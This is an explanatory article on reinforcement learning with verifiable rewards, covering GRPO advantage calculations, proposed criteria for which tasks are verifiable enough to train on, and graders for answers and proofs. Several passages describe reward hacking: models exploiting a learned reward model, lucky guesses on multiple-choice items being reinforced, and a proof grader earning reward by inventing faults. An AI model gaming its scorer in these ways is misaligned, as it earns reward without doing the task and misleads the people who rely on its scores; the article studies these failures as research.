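# Which tasks are verifiable enough for reinforcement learning: the proposed criteria and how well they predict progress

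## How a model learns from an automatic check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model by having it attempt a task many times and rewarding each attempt according to an automatic check. Developers use it mainly for mathematics and programming, where a computer can often tell a right answer from a wrong one. Because the method depends on the check, several researchers have listed the properties a task needs for its check to be good enough to train on.

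A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by randomly drawing a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Because the draws are random, the model can produce different answers to the same question. An attempt is one complete answer, including any reasoning the model writes along the way. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and training changes them.

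A verifier is whatever scores an attempt. It may be an answer key, a test suite for code, a program that checks formal proofs, or a second model that applies a list of requirements. The score is the reward, which in the simplest case is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one.

### One training step

Suppose a model is asked eight times for the sum of all multiples of 7 between 1 and 100, and the answer key lists 735. Two attempts end in 735. One leaves out 98 and ends in 637, one includes 105 and ends in 840, and the other four are wrong for other reasons. The verifier compares the final number from each attempt with the key and gives two attempts a 1 and six a 0. It doesn't check the reasoning, so an attempt that reached 735 through two errors that cancel out would also get a 1.

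The training program now has to turn eight rewards into a change of the weights. A widely used recipe is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced. It compares each attempt only with the other attempts at the same question:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

In the example the mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The two correct attempts lie 0.75 above it and the six wrong ones 0.25 below, so the average squared distance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) / 8 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. A correct attempt therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The two positive advantages and the six negative ones cancel exactly, and *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a proof that they always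 do. (Some software divides by seven instead of eight when it computes the standard deviation. The advantages are then +1.62 and −0.54, which changes nothing of substance.)

When rewards are 0 or 1, the calculation depends only on the pass rate p, the share of attempts that are correct. *SPPO* (2026) derives a value of √((1 − p)/p) for a correct attempt and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a wrong one. The values for a group of eight are as follows.

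| Correct attempts out of 8 | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | – |

A single success on a hard question has a strong effect on the model, and so does a single failure on an easy one. The absolute size of the reward doesn't affect the advantage. If the verifier had given 10 points for a correct answer, the mean would be 2.5, the standard deviation 4.33 and the advantage still +1.73.

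Finally, the program updates the weights. For every token in an attempt, it computes how each weight would have to change to make that token more probable at that position. It multiplies that direction by the attempt's advantage, averages over the group and moves the weights slightly. This makes tokens in the two correct attempts more probable and tokens in the six wrong ones less probable. In the basic form, every token in an attempt has the same advantage, so a sensible first line in a failed attempt becomes less probable along with the error that made the attempt fail. This evens out only over many attempts, because sensible first lines appear more often in attempts that succeed.

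Two limits keep a training step from changing the model too much. The program stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved by more than a set proportion. With a limit of 20%, if a token in a correct attempt starts at a probability of 0.30, raising it above 0.36 brings no further reward. The program also applies a KL penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually an earlier copy of the same model.

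DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports the scale of the training run for a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The run lasted 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. It therefore required scores for about 5.3 million attempts, each up to tens of thousands of tokens long. An answer key scored the mathematics and test suites scored the code. The model also received a second reward, of equal weight, for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. On the 2024 papers of AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, the share of single attempts that were correct rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

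### When every attempt gets the same reward

In the top and bottom rows of the table, the eight attempts all fail or all succeed. Every reward then equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. Standard software sets the advantage to zero in that case, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes. Other versions add a tiny constant to the denominator, which also gives zero. The reward then contributes nothing to the change of the weights, and according to a short proof in *ExTra* (2026), only the KL penalty remains, if the developer uses one.

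*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment on this case. It sampled 512 attempts per problem from a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and selected 190 problems that the model had solved either every time or never. When the model was trained on those 190, the advantages vanished, and the change that remained came mostly from the pull towards the reference model.

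Even if the verifier scores all eight attempts correctly, the model learns nothing when the scores are all the same, because learning comes from differences within the group. Whether the scores differ depends on the model as much as on the task, so the same problem can be useless at the start of a run, useful in the middle and useless again at the end. OpenAI's developer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* states that a model with a 0% success rate at a task cannot improve at it by this method.

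It is harder to say how much such dead groups harm training. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compares two variants of GRPO over many checkpoints and finds that the larger the share of problems with no correct attempt, the worse the model's relative performance (a correlation of −0.86). But a weaker model fails more problems anyway, so the correlation cannot show that dead groups made it weak. Dead groups do clearly waste computation, and engineers have found ways to work around this. *EP-GRPO* (2026) surveys remedies including DAPO, which detects groups with identical rewards and samples again, and GRESO, which tries to predict which questions will produce such groups and skips them.

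### Human examples and human preferences

Before RLVR, developers mostly shaped a trained model in two other ways, and many still use all three in sequence.

In supervised fine-tuning, somebody writes a good answer and training raises the probability of every token in it. In Shao and colleagues' comparison of training methods, each of those tokens gets a coefficient of 1, where GRPO would use the advantage. The model doesn't attempt the problem itself, so nothing is marked wrong. For the multiples of 7, supervised fine-tuning requires a full worked solution, while RLVR requires only the final answer, 735, and the model has to work out how to reach it. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning for R1-Zero because it hypothesized that human reasoning patterns might hold the model back. R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had already gone through large-scale training on text. It was strong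 at mathematics, but its output was unpleasant to read and mixed English and Chinese in one chain of reasoning. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the company went back to collecting thousands of examples written in a conversational style.

Shao and colleagues also tested whether a 1.3-billion-parameter model learns more from fresh attempts. They fine-tuned one copy on correct attempts sampled once, before training began, and another on correct attempts sampled from the model as it changed. The two copies performed similarly early in training, but the one trained on fresh attempts later did clearly better. Training with GRPO worked better still. Unlike the other two methods, GRPO penalized bad attempts, but it also used a graded score from a learned model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

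Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is closer to RLVR because it also samples attempts, scores them and shifts probability towards the better ones. The score comes from a reward model, a second neural network trained on comparisons between pairs of answers to predict which one a person would prefer. RLHF can therefore train a model on requests that have no answer key, such as a request for a letter of condolence. But the score is only an estimate of what a person would prefer, and a model that makes millions of attempts will find text that the reward model overrates. Reward hacking means earning a high score through a fault in the scorer, without doing the task.

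DeepSeek gave this as its reason for keeping learned reward models out of the reasoning part of its training. It used them for helpfulness and safety, where it had no rule to check answers against. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers, judged by another language model instead of a person. DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. The two methods overlap, though, since GRPO was first used with a learned reward model whose training labels came from checking answers against a rule.

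### Where the method came from

OpenAI made the approach famous before outsiders could inspect it. On 12 September 2024 it announced o1, a model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that accuracy kept rising as the company used more computing for reinforcement learning. On the 2024 AIME papers o1 solved 74% of problems with one attempt each, against 12% for its predecessor GPT-4o. OpenAI did not disclose in the announcement how it had scored the attempts during training. In November, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in *Tülu 3* (2024), where it was the last stage of a fully open training recipe. They replaced the reward model in the RLHF set-up with a verification function that gave 10 points for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and they credited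 earlier work that had done much the same for mathematics alone. They used an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), so RLVR does not imply GRPO. Their roughly 30,000 prompts covered school and competition mathematics and instructions that a short program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs. The gains were modest: the 8-billion-parameter model went from 84.3% to 87.6% on grade-school problems and from 42.0% to 43.7% on competition ones. Adding the reward model's score to the verified reward gave worse results than the verified reward alone. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1 with its method, settings and weights, and other groups could see how much a plain correctness check might improve a large model.

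### Asymmetry of verification

All of this assumes that checking an attempt takes little effort, but for some tasks checking is infeasible. The researcher Jason Wei starts from this difference between tasks in his essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), then names five properties that make a task trainable. Asymmetry of verification is the difference in effort between solving a task and checking a proposed solution.

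A sudoku is much easier to check than to solve. The solver may have to try and discard many candidates, while the checker looks once through nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much effort as computing it, because the obvious check is to add them again. An essay can take longer to check than to write, because the checker has to trace each claim to a source. Wei says many scientific hypotheses are also harder to check than to propose. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years.

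These positions can shift, and Wei considers this one of the most important things to understand about them. Work done in advance can make a task easier to check. Once somebody has added the two 900-digit numbers correctly, any further attempt can be checked by comparing the digits. Good test cases make a programming problem easier to check because nobody has to read tediously through the code. Preparation sometimes helps only partly. If the task is to name a Dutch soccer player, a list of famous players is enough to check many answers, but obscure names still have to be looked up.

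This matters more for RLVR than the raw asymmetry does. Training requires many attempts at each question, so the work of preparing an answer key, however large, is spread over all of them, and what matters is the effort of each additional check. Without a key, the addition problem takes a person about as long to check as to solve, but with one it becomes a good training task. An answer key can't do the same for the essay, because every attempt makes different claims and nobody can look them all up beforehand.

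## The lists of criteria and what their authors claim

Checking work against an answer key or a test suite takes little effort, but the check may still be too crude or too easy to fool for training. Between December 2024 and 2026, several people listed what else a task needs. OpenAI was advising customers, a programmer was thinking about the future of his profession, two well-known AI researchers wanted to know where AI would improve next, and two other researchers wanted to rank every job in the United States. Their lists overlap a good deal, but their claims about them differ more.

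### From using models to training them

In March 2025 the programmer Alperen Keles argued in *Verifiability is the Limit* that the work of checking code limits what people can build with language models. He was writing about programmers who use finished models and hardly mentioned training. He says all software has to be correct by some standard, even if the standard for a party website is that the host looks at it and finds nothing missing. A model can write both the code and the tests, but somebody still has to confirm that the tests match what the software is for.

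Keles used this to explain why models seemed to be more popular for building user interfaces than for server code, though he admitted that the evidence for this difference was anecdotal. He suggested that interfaces are easier to check, because a glance at the page shows what went wrong. He questioned the usual explanation, that the public code models learn from contains a lot of interfaces, because server code is almost as common and more uniform. He ended by tentatively predicting that language models can succeed in every domain that has a perfect oracle, meaning a source of feedback that returns a verdict of correct or incorrect every time. Almost no useful software has one, but games do, and so do programming contests, where a judging program runs each entry.

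Keles doesn't count proof assistants, the programs that check formal proofs, as perfect oracles, because they can't tell a user whether a half-finished proof is on a good path. A contest judge can't do that for a half-finished program either, so his examples don't quite fit his definition. Some of the other lists treat this kind of feedback on unfinished work as a separate property.

Wei recommended Keles's post at the end of his own essay, which came out in July 2025 and is about training. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* he states that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He adds that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Five properties make a task verifiable in his sense:

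- Objective truth means that "everyone agrees what good solutions are". A completed sudoku qualifies, while a poem usually doesn't.
- A task is fast to verify if checking any one solution takes a few seconds.
- It is scalable to verify if a developer can check many solutions at the same time. An expert who needs five seconds per answer is fast but doesn't scale.
- Low noise means that the result of the check follows the quality of the solution as closely as possible. A test suite that misses a serious bug is noisy.
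- Continuous reward means that it is easy to rank many solutions to a single problem by how good they are. The running time of a program gives such a ranking, and a pass mark doesn't.

Wei argues that a neural network learns most when a task meets all five criteria, because training can then make many updates and each one carries a lot of information. He puts great weight on speed, which he considers the reason the digital world has progressed so much faster than the physical one.

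His claim is less precise than the word "law" suggests. He doesn't explain how to measure verifiability, how to weigh the properties against each other or what to expect of a task that has four of them. "Proportional" can hardly mean that a task twice as verifiable takes half the effort. Readers can test only the weaker claim that, of two otherwise similar tasks, the one with more of the properties should be easier to train a model on.

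The continuous reward criterion also has a problem. Wei notes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the other four properties, but that most of them mark answers only as right or wrong. He suggests averaging the marks over many examples, which produces a continuous score for the model as a whole. But his definition requires a way to rank two wrong answers to the same problem, which the average doesn't provide.

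Wei's example of a task with all five properties is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 identical smaller hexagons. A computer can immediately check any proposed arrangement and rank it by the size of the outer hexagon, though proving that no smaller hexagon would work is much harder. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best, worked on problems like this. Wei points out that such a system can focus entirely on one problem. Machine-learning researchers normally worry about this because they want a model to handle problems it has not seen, but an open scientific question needs only one good answer. Wei believes that AI will solve every solvable problem with these five properties "in the next few years".

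The few years are Wei's forecast, not part of the law. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, another version of the essay published as a web page, Wei calls the law "verifier's rule" and distinguishes it from P = NP, the open question in computer science of, roughly, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Wei's rule doesn't specify how long AI will take. It is also broader, because he applies it to physical problems, such as finding the best catalyst for a chemical reaction or the car shape with the fastest quarter-mile, provided that someone builds a way to measure the results quickly and at scale.

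### Conditions that depend on the model

Wei's properties describe a task and its check. A developer training a model has to consider the model too, and OpenAI's advice to its customers covers all three. In December 2024 the company previewed reinforcement fine-tuning, a service that let customers train one of its reasoning models with a grader, OpenAI's word for a verifier. OpenAI is now winding down its whole fine-tuning platform and no longer admits new users. Because that decision also affects other fine-tuning methods, it is weak evidence about whether the advice was sound.

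The developer guide recommends tasks on which experts agree. To test for agreement, it suggests having qualified people work independently, with only the instructions and information that the model gets, and seeing whether they reach the same answer. This is more precise than Wei's "everyone agrees", because two doctors may agree on a diagnosis after both have met the patient, while the task would still be ambiguous for a model that sees only the notes. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases*, a companion page, adds that the grader must produce its score "without a person in the loop". It also recommends a smooth score, one that rises gradually as answers improve.

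The guide also rules out tasks at which the model always fails or always succeeds, because the model can't learn from attempts that all get the same score. A task can therefore meet all of Wei's criteria and still be useless for training a particular model.

OpenAI also warns against tasks that reward guessing. Multiple-choice questions can have undisputed answers that a computer checks instantly, but with four options, a model that guesses blindly earns the reward on a quarter of its attempts. Training then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the lucky guess. OpenAI suggests adding more options or asking for an open answer.

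This is hard to do completely, as OpenAI's own worked example shows. A fictional company has a security policy, and the model has to answer questions about it with a label (yes, no or needs review) and an explanation. The grader compares the label with a key, a second model scores the explanation between 0 and 1, and each part counts for half. Suppose the question is whether the company encrypts data while sending it. The policy doesn't mention this, so the correct label is "needs review". Three possible attempts would score as follows:

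- the right label with a fully correct explanation: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1
- the right label by luck, with a vague claim that encryption protects all data, which OpenAI's sample gradings put at 0.25: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625
- the wrong label "yes", with a claim that the company encrypts data both in storage and in transit, which they put at 0.5: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

The scores are smooth, as OpenAI recommends. Even so, a lucky pick among three labels can earn more than half of the full reward.

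### From trainable tasks to forecasts

In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, gave a shorter list and used it to think about jobs. In the 1980s, he argues, the best sign that computers would take over a job was that a programmer could specify its rules, as with typing and bookkeeping. With neural networks, developers specify an objective and use training to search for a program that meets it, so the best sign is now whether somebody can verify the result. AI has to be able to practise the task, which in Karpathy's terms requires an environment that is resettable (a new attempt can start), efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable (an automated process can reward any attempt).

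Wei's list has no counterpart to "resettable", which matters when an attempt changes the conditions for the next one. A model can attempt the same equation sixteen times, but a sales agent can make a first offer to a customer only once. A developer can replace the customer with a simulation that can be restarted, but the model then learns what works on the simulation, which may not work on real customers.

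"Efficient" also covers more than Wei's speed and scale, because it applies to making an attempt as well as checking it. "Rewardable" is a weaker requirement than objective truth. Karpathy's examples of verifiable tasks include mathematics, code and the amount of time people spend watching videos, which a company can measure automatically without anyone agreeing on which videos are good.

Karpathy concludes from these conditions that models improve rapidly at verifiable tasks, possibly surpassing the best experts, but lag at creative and strategic tasks and at those that combine knowledge of the world with context and common sense. He says improvement at the lagging tasks has to come from imitating people, which he considers a weaker method, or from transfer, which developers can only hope for.

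Wei had made similar claims in a talk to the Stanford AI Club. Kim (2025) posted the talk's abstract in *Key Ideas in AI in 2025* on 28 October 2025, after Wei had moved from OpenAI to Meta. In the talk he repeated the five properties and added other predictors, which listeners wrote down slightly differently. *AI in 2025*, a written summary, gives three: AI improves faster on digital tasks, tasks that people find easy and tasks with abundant data. *Jason Wei — 3 Key Ideas in AI in 2025* adds an exception. A task with a single clear metric can do without existing data, because a system can generate its own by trying things and scoring them, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. *Asymmetry of Verification*, an essay by the investment firm Founder Collective, counts the metric as a separate, fourth predictor and adds a fifth, whether AI can exceed human limitations.

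According to *AI in 2025*, Wei said that AI research could be automated by 2027 and that software development would speed up enormously. He said plumbing and hairdressing would probably stay very hard for AI, and joked that planning a date night that satisfies his girlfriend was impossible. He expected abilities to improve at very different rates and rejected the idea of a sudden takeoff in which AI becomes superhuman at everything at once.

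Founder Collective argues that all these predictors come down to verification. Its main example is translation, where AI handles the 50 or so most common languages well but struggles with Tlingit, an Indigenous language of Alaska and western Canada. The essay attributes this to a lack of data to check translations against. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model trained on very little Tlingit would start with a pass rate near zero even with a perfect checker.

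Plumbing is a clearer counterexample. Anyone can see within minutes whether a repaired pipe still leaks, but attempts are slow and expensive because a robot would have to repair thousands of real pipes. If AI stays bad at plumbing, the prediction in Wei's talk will have been correct, but that would lend little support to verifier's law, because the reason would be that plumbing is physical and attempts are expensive.

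### Scoring 894 occupations

None of these lists comes with numbers, but *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) provides some. Older measures of how much AI affects each job mostly record what language models can already help with, and the two researchers wanted to measure what models could learn next. They took all 17,951 tasks for 894 occupations in O*NET, an American database that describes occupations through short task statements, and had a language model (Gemini 3.8 Flash) rate how feasible it would be to build a reinforcement learning environment for each task.

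The model first gave a score of zero to any task that requires a body, such as laying stone, and did not assess it further. It then rated each remaining task from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions.

| Dimension | What a score of 1 means | What a score of 10 means |
|---|---|---|
| Verification method | Only rare experts can judge, and they disagree | A program can check the result with certainty |
| Environment simulability | Needs live markets or real people with something at stake | Already digital and almost free to copy |
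| State observability | Key information is tacit or bodily | All relevant information is in digital form |
| Task variability | Every case is unique | All cases have the same structure |
| Sequential decision depth | Dozens of decisions that depend on each other | One input and one output |
| Feedback density | Rare, late and only for the whole | Immediate and separate for each step |
| Tool accessibility | Complicated graphical software without scripting | Plain text, code or a machine interface |
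| Output tangibility | The quality lies in a process or relationship | A self-contained product that a grader can inspect |

The RL Feasibility Index of a task rescales the average of the eight scores to run from 0 to 100:

index = (average score − 1) / 9 × 100

A task that scores 8 on every dimension therefore gets (8 − 1) / 9 × 100 = 77.8. An occupation's index is the average of its tasks' scores, with more weight on those that O*NET rates as important.

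Of the 17,893 tasks with a valid score, 43.9% failed the physical gate. The highest-ranked occupations are data entry keyers (76.1), proofreaders (75.5), payroll clerks (75.2) and order clerks (74.3). Forty-seven occupations score zero, including dishwashers, stonemasons and housekeeping cleaners. Among large occupational groups, computing and mathematical jobs have the highest average, at 56.1, and construction jobs have the lowest, at 7.6.

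Some of the results depend on weighting the eight dimensions equally, which is debatable. A task with the lowest possible score for verification and a 9 for everything else averages (1 + 7 × 9) / 8 = 8, so its index is again 77.8, higher than that of any occupation on the list. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink defend equal weights by saying that a verifiable task nobody can simulate is no more trainable than a task that is easy to simulate but impossible to verify. This supports treating the two properties alike but is a poor reason to average them, because if training needs both, a very low score on either should pull the whole index down, as failing the physical gate does.

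In practice such lopsided tasks are probably rare, because the scores tend to rise and fall together. The researchers tested this with a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of the eight scores that captures the most variation between tasks. The best combination captured 69.0% of the variation, compared with about 12.5% if the scores were unrelated. Only tool accessibility varied largely on its own. Tasks that are easy to check also tend to be easy to simulate and to give frequent feedback, so when AI improves at one of them, it is hard to tell which property was responsible. Part of the overlap may come from the scoring itself, because one model gave all eight scores in a single response, and its overall assessment of a task could have influenced each of them.

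The ranking hardly depends on which model does the scoring. Occupation scores from GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 correlate with Gemini's at about 0.97. But all three models worked from the same instructions, which include the claim that reinforcement learning is most effective on tasks with verifiable outcomes. The index assumes this, so it can't be evidence for the claim. The models also had to count methods that are plausibly achievable within five years, so a task may score high even if nobody can train on it yet.

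Testing the index would require comparing it with what AI later learns to do. The tasks on which it disagrees with an older index would be useful for this. Eloundou and colleagues (2024) built that older index by rating whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. Across all occupations the two indices correlate at 0.912, largely because both give physical work low scores. Among the tasks that pass the physical gate, the correlation drops to 0.379. Power plant operators and air traffic controllers score high on trainability but low on the older index, and the reverse is true for writers, editors and physicists. If the new index is right, AI should improve faster at monitoring a power plant than at writing, given similar effort by developers. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink suggest comparing the index with the actual adoption of automation as a next step. The results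 would be harder to interpret, because adoption also depends on wages, laws and the cost of building the training environment.

*Data-driven automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) presents a related economic model in which the data a task generates determines how far automation proceeds. As Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink summarize it, verifiable tasks with frequent reward signals produce more useful training data. The data improves the algorithm, which then does more of the task and so produces more data. A small initial advantage in verifiability could therefore become a large one.

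### Where the lists differ

The table sets the lists side by side. A dash means that the author doesn't mention the property.

| Property | OpenAI | Keles | Wei | Karpathy | Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on what is right | Experts agree independently | Result matches the creator's intent | Objective truth | – | Verification method |
| Score without a person | Required | A person may check | Implied by speed and scale | Rewardable | Verification method, output tangibility |
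| Many attempts or checks | – | – | Fast, scalable | Efficient | Environment simulability |
| Fresh start for each attempt | – | – | – | Resettable | Environment simulability |
| Score follows real quality | Guess-proof, hard to exploit | Perfect oracle | Low noise | – | Verification method, in part |
| Partial credit or feedback on the way | Smooth score | Missing from proof assistants | Continuous reward | – | Feedback density |
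| Some success at the start | Required | – | – | – | Assumes a capable model |
| Digital work | – | Software only | Added in the Stanford talk | – | Physical gate |

These differences can change whether a task qualifies. A four-option quiz with an answer key is resettable, efficient and rewardable, so it meets all of Karpathy's conditions, but OpenAI would tell a customer to rewrite it. Karpathy doesn't require the reward to be accurate, only automated, so a reward that a model can exploit still qualifies. Only OpenAI makes the model's current ability a condition, perhaps because it was advising people who would otherwise pay for a training run that taught the model nothing.

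### Three claims that need different evidence

Writers often conflate three claims: that AI is easier to train on verifiable tasks, that it improves faster at them in practice, and that it will eventually solve every verifiable task that can be solved. Evidence for one claim may be irrelevant to another.

Wei's law opens with the claim that verifiable tasks are easier to train models on, and the RL Feasibility Index is based on the same assumption. The claim applies when other things are equal, so a researcher can test it directly by training the same model on the same problems with the same amount of compute and changing only the verifier, for instance by making it slower or having it accept some wrong answers. Such experiments can also separate properties that usually occur together.

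Karpathy claims, and Wei's talk predicts, that verifiable tasks improve faster in practice. Testing this means looking at what models could do from year to year, which depends on much besides the verifier. Developers may have spent more money on mathematics and code because these are easy to measure or because customers pay for them. Models also started with different abilities in different fields. Progress is easier to see where an automatic check exists, so some of the apparent lag in other tasks may reflect a lack of good measurements. Verifiable tasks could thus improve faster even if they were no easier to train. Conversely, if training on mathematics made a model much better at writing essays, essay writing might keep pace even though nobody can check essays easily.

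The claim that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify is much stronger than the claim that such tasks are easier for AI. Only the weaker claim allows for tasks that have a perfect verifier but remain out of reach, for example because no model ever stumbles on a first success. Keles makes a similar prediction about domains with perfect oracles, but he calls it tentative and says only that models can succeed there. Wei's law gives no date, so no failure can refute it, because a problem that is unsolved today may be solved later or may have no solution. His forecast that problems with all five properties will be solved within the next few years is more useful to test because it could turn out wrong.

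## Objective truth: when judges agree on what a good answer is

Wei calls the first of his five properties objective truth, but in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* he defines it by agreement: everyone agrees what good solutions are. For a sudoku, truth and agreement go together. For other tasks they can come apart, and neither helps in training unless the verifier can get at the answer. His definition therefore merges three conditions:

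- There is a fact of the matter, so that some answers are better than others whatever anyone thinks of them.
- Competent judges agree about which answers are good.
- The verifier has access to the answer while training is going on.

### Fact, agreement and access

Suppose a developer asks a model whether a certain company will still exist in ten years. The question will have a factual answer, and judges agree that they can find it by looking the company up in ten years, but no verifier can score an attempt until then. The developer can get around this by asking about events that have already happened but the model hasn't read about, so that its forecasts can be checked against known outcomes.

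A poem fails for a different reason, which is that two experienced editors may disagree about whether it is any good. A program can count the lines of a sonnet and check its rhymes, but the editors may still disagree. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026), an essay on how to tell whether a model's answer is correct, leaves out poems and paintings because people judge them by social norms or personal feeling. The developer could use one editor's taste as the reward, but the model would then learn to please that editor.

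A question can meet Wei's definition of objective truth even when the answer judges agree on is false. In 1980 most doctors would have said that stress and excess acid cause stomach ulcers, but researchers later traced most ulcers to a bacterium. An exam question about the cause of ulcers would have met Wei's definition in 1980, and it would also have passed OpenAI's test of whether experts agree independently. A model trained on that question would have received a consistent reward, and its pass rate would have risen as it learned the error. Reinforcement learning works the same way whether or not the answer key is true, so truth matters mainly to the people who use the model afterwards.

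| Task | Fact of the matter | Agreement | Access during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Yes | Yes | From the puzzle itself |
| Competition mathematics | Yes | Yes | With an answer key |
| Whether a company survives ten years | Yes, in ten years | On how to settle it | None yet |
| Whether a bison-and-broccoli diet is healthy | Yes | Not yet | After years of study |
| Cause of ulcers, asked in 1980 | Yes | Yes, on a wrong answer | Only to the wrong answer |
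| Quality of a poem | Disputed | Little | Only to its form |

### Answer keys and advance preparation

You can check a completed sudoku using only the grid and the rules. Without an answer key, though, checking a proposed numerical answer to a competition problem is almost as hard as solving the problem. The blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* calls the key privileged information. According to the post, search systems such as AlphaEvolve suit problems that come with their own check, while RLVR suits collections of related problems with known answers.

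Somebody usually has to solve a problem before it can have an answer key. Training with answer keys is therefore mostly limited to solved problems, and its value depends on how well the model then does on problems without a key. Training on problems whose solutions can be checked without a key doesn't have this limit, because the check works even if nobody has found a solution. Wei's example of packing 11 hexagons is one such problem.

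Wei points out that preparing an answer key or a test suite makes a task more verifiable, so verifiability doesn't depend on the task alone. Fields differ in how much of this preparation people have already done for reasons unrelated to AI. Examiners have been writing answer keys for law and medicine for generations, but hardly anyone has written them for negotiating a lease. If AI improves faster at law exams than at negotiation, the existing keys are part of the reason.

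Even with an answer key, a simple rule often can't tell whether an attempt matches it. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that only 60.3% of real mathematical exam questions had a single numerical answer that a rule could check. Among exam questions from many subjects, the share was 45.4%. For the rest, they gave a language model the question, the reference answer and the last step of the attempt, and asked it whether the attempt's answer matched the reference.

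*LLM's Verification Problem* argues that having one model check another adds little credibility if checking is almost as hard as solving. A reference answer largely removes this difficulty, because the grader has information that the solver lacks and only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. Su and colleagues found that two graders, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and GPT-4o, agreed closely on this. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was above 0.86 in mathematics and above 0.88 on the college-level questions. This agreement doesn't show that the grades were correct, since both models would repeat any mistake in the reference answers.

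The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, with two kinds of verifier. One was a fixed rule that looked for the reference answer in the attempt. The other was a 7-billion-parameter grader. Before training, the model answered 43.4% of the mathematics questions and 15.0% of the college-level questions correctly. Afterwards it scored as follows:

| Verifier | Training questions | Mathematics | College subjects |
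|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 20,000 | 58.2% | 26.2% |
| Fixed rule | 100,000 | 51.7% | 16.9% |
| Model grader | 20,000 | 63.4% | 30.8% |
| Model grader | 100,000 | 65.0% | 35.0% |

As the number of training questions grew, the model got worse when the rule scored its answers and better when the grader did. The comparison somewhat favours the grader, which had learned from the verdicts of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the same model that marked the tests. But the experiment did extend training to law, economics and psychology, using questions that experts had already answered. The researchers took these questions from multiple-choice exams and deleted the wrong options, so the verifier could rely on existing agreement about the right answers.

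### Grading a proof without a key

An answer key is of limited use for grading mathematical proofs, because two correct proofs of the same theorem may have little in common. Mathematicians still agree fairly well on whether a proof is valid, even when they haven't seen another proof of the theorem. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used this agreement to build a verifier.

They collected 17,503 competition problems that require proofs, had a model write candidate proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with minor errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. They then trained a grader to list the faults in a proof and predict the expert's score. Its reward for the prediction was 1 minus the difference between its score and the expert's, so if it predicted 1 and the expert had given 0.5, the reward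 was 0.5.

The grader could still earn full reward by giving a bad proof a low score and inventing the faults. The team had mathematicians assess the grader's criticisms as well, trained a second grader on those assessments, and multiplied the first grader's reward by the second one's score. The second grader's average score for the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, though the first grader was trained to raise that score.

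The model that writes proofs must also grade them, with the proof counting for 0.76 of the reward and the self-assessment for 0.24. A worthless proof still earns 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 1 = 0.24 if the self-assessment accurately describes its faults, but nothing if the self-assessment rates it perfect. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced the human ones entirely. To produce these labels, the system graded each new proof many times and used further checks to confirm any faults it reported.

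For the hardest problems, the finished model kept a pool of proofs, each graded 64 times, and repeatedly revised the best ones. Human experts marked the results. The model solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90. These scores reflect heavy computation during the test as well as training, but they still show that a task can be trainable when no answer key exists and no program can check the answer with certainty.

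Proofs are a favourable case because experts can check criticisms of a proof as well as the proof itself. A mathematician can check the criticism that step four doesn't follow from step three, but there is no comparable way to check the criticism that a poem lacks feeling.

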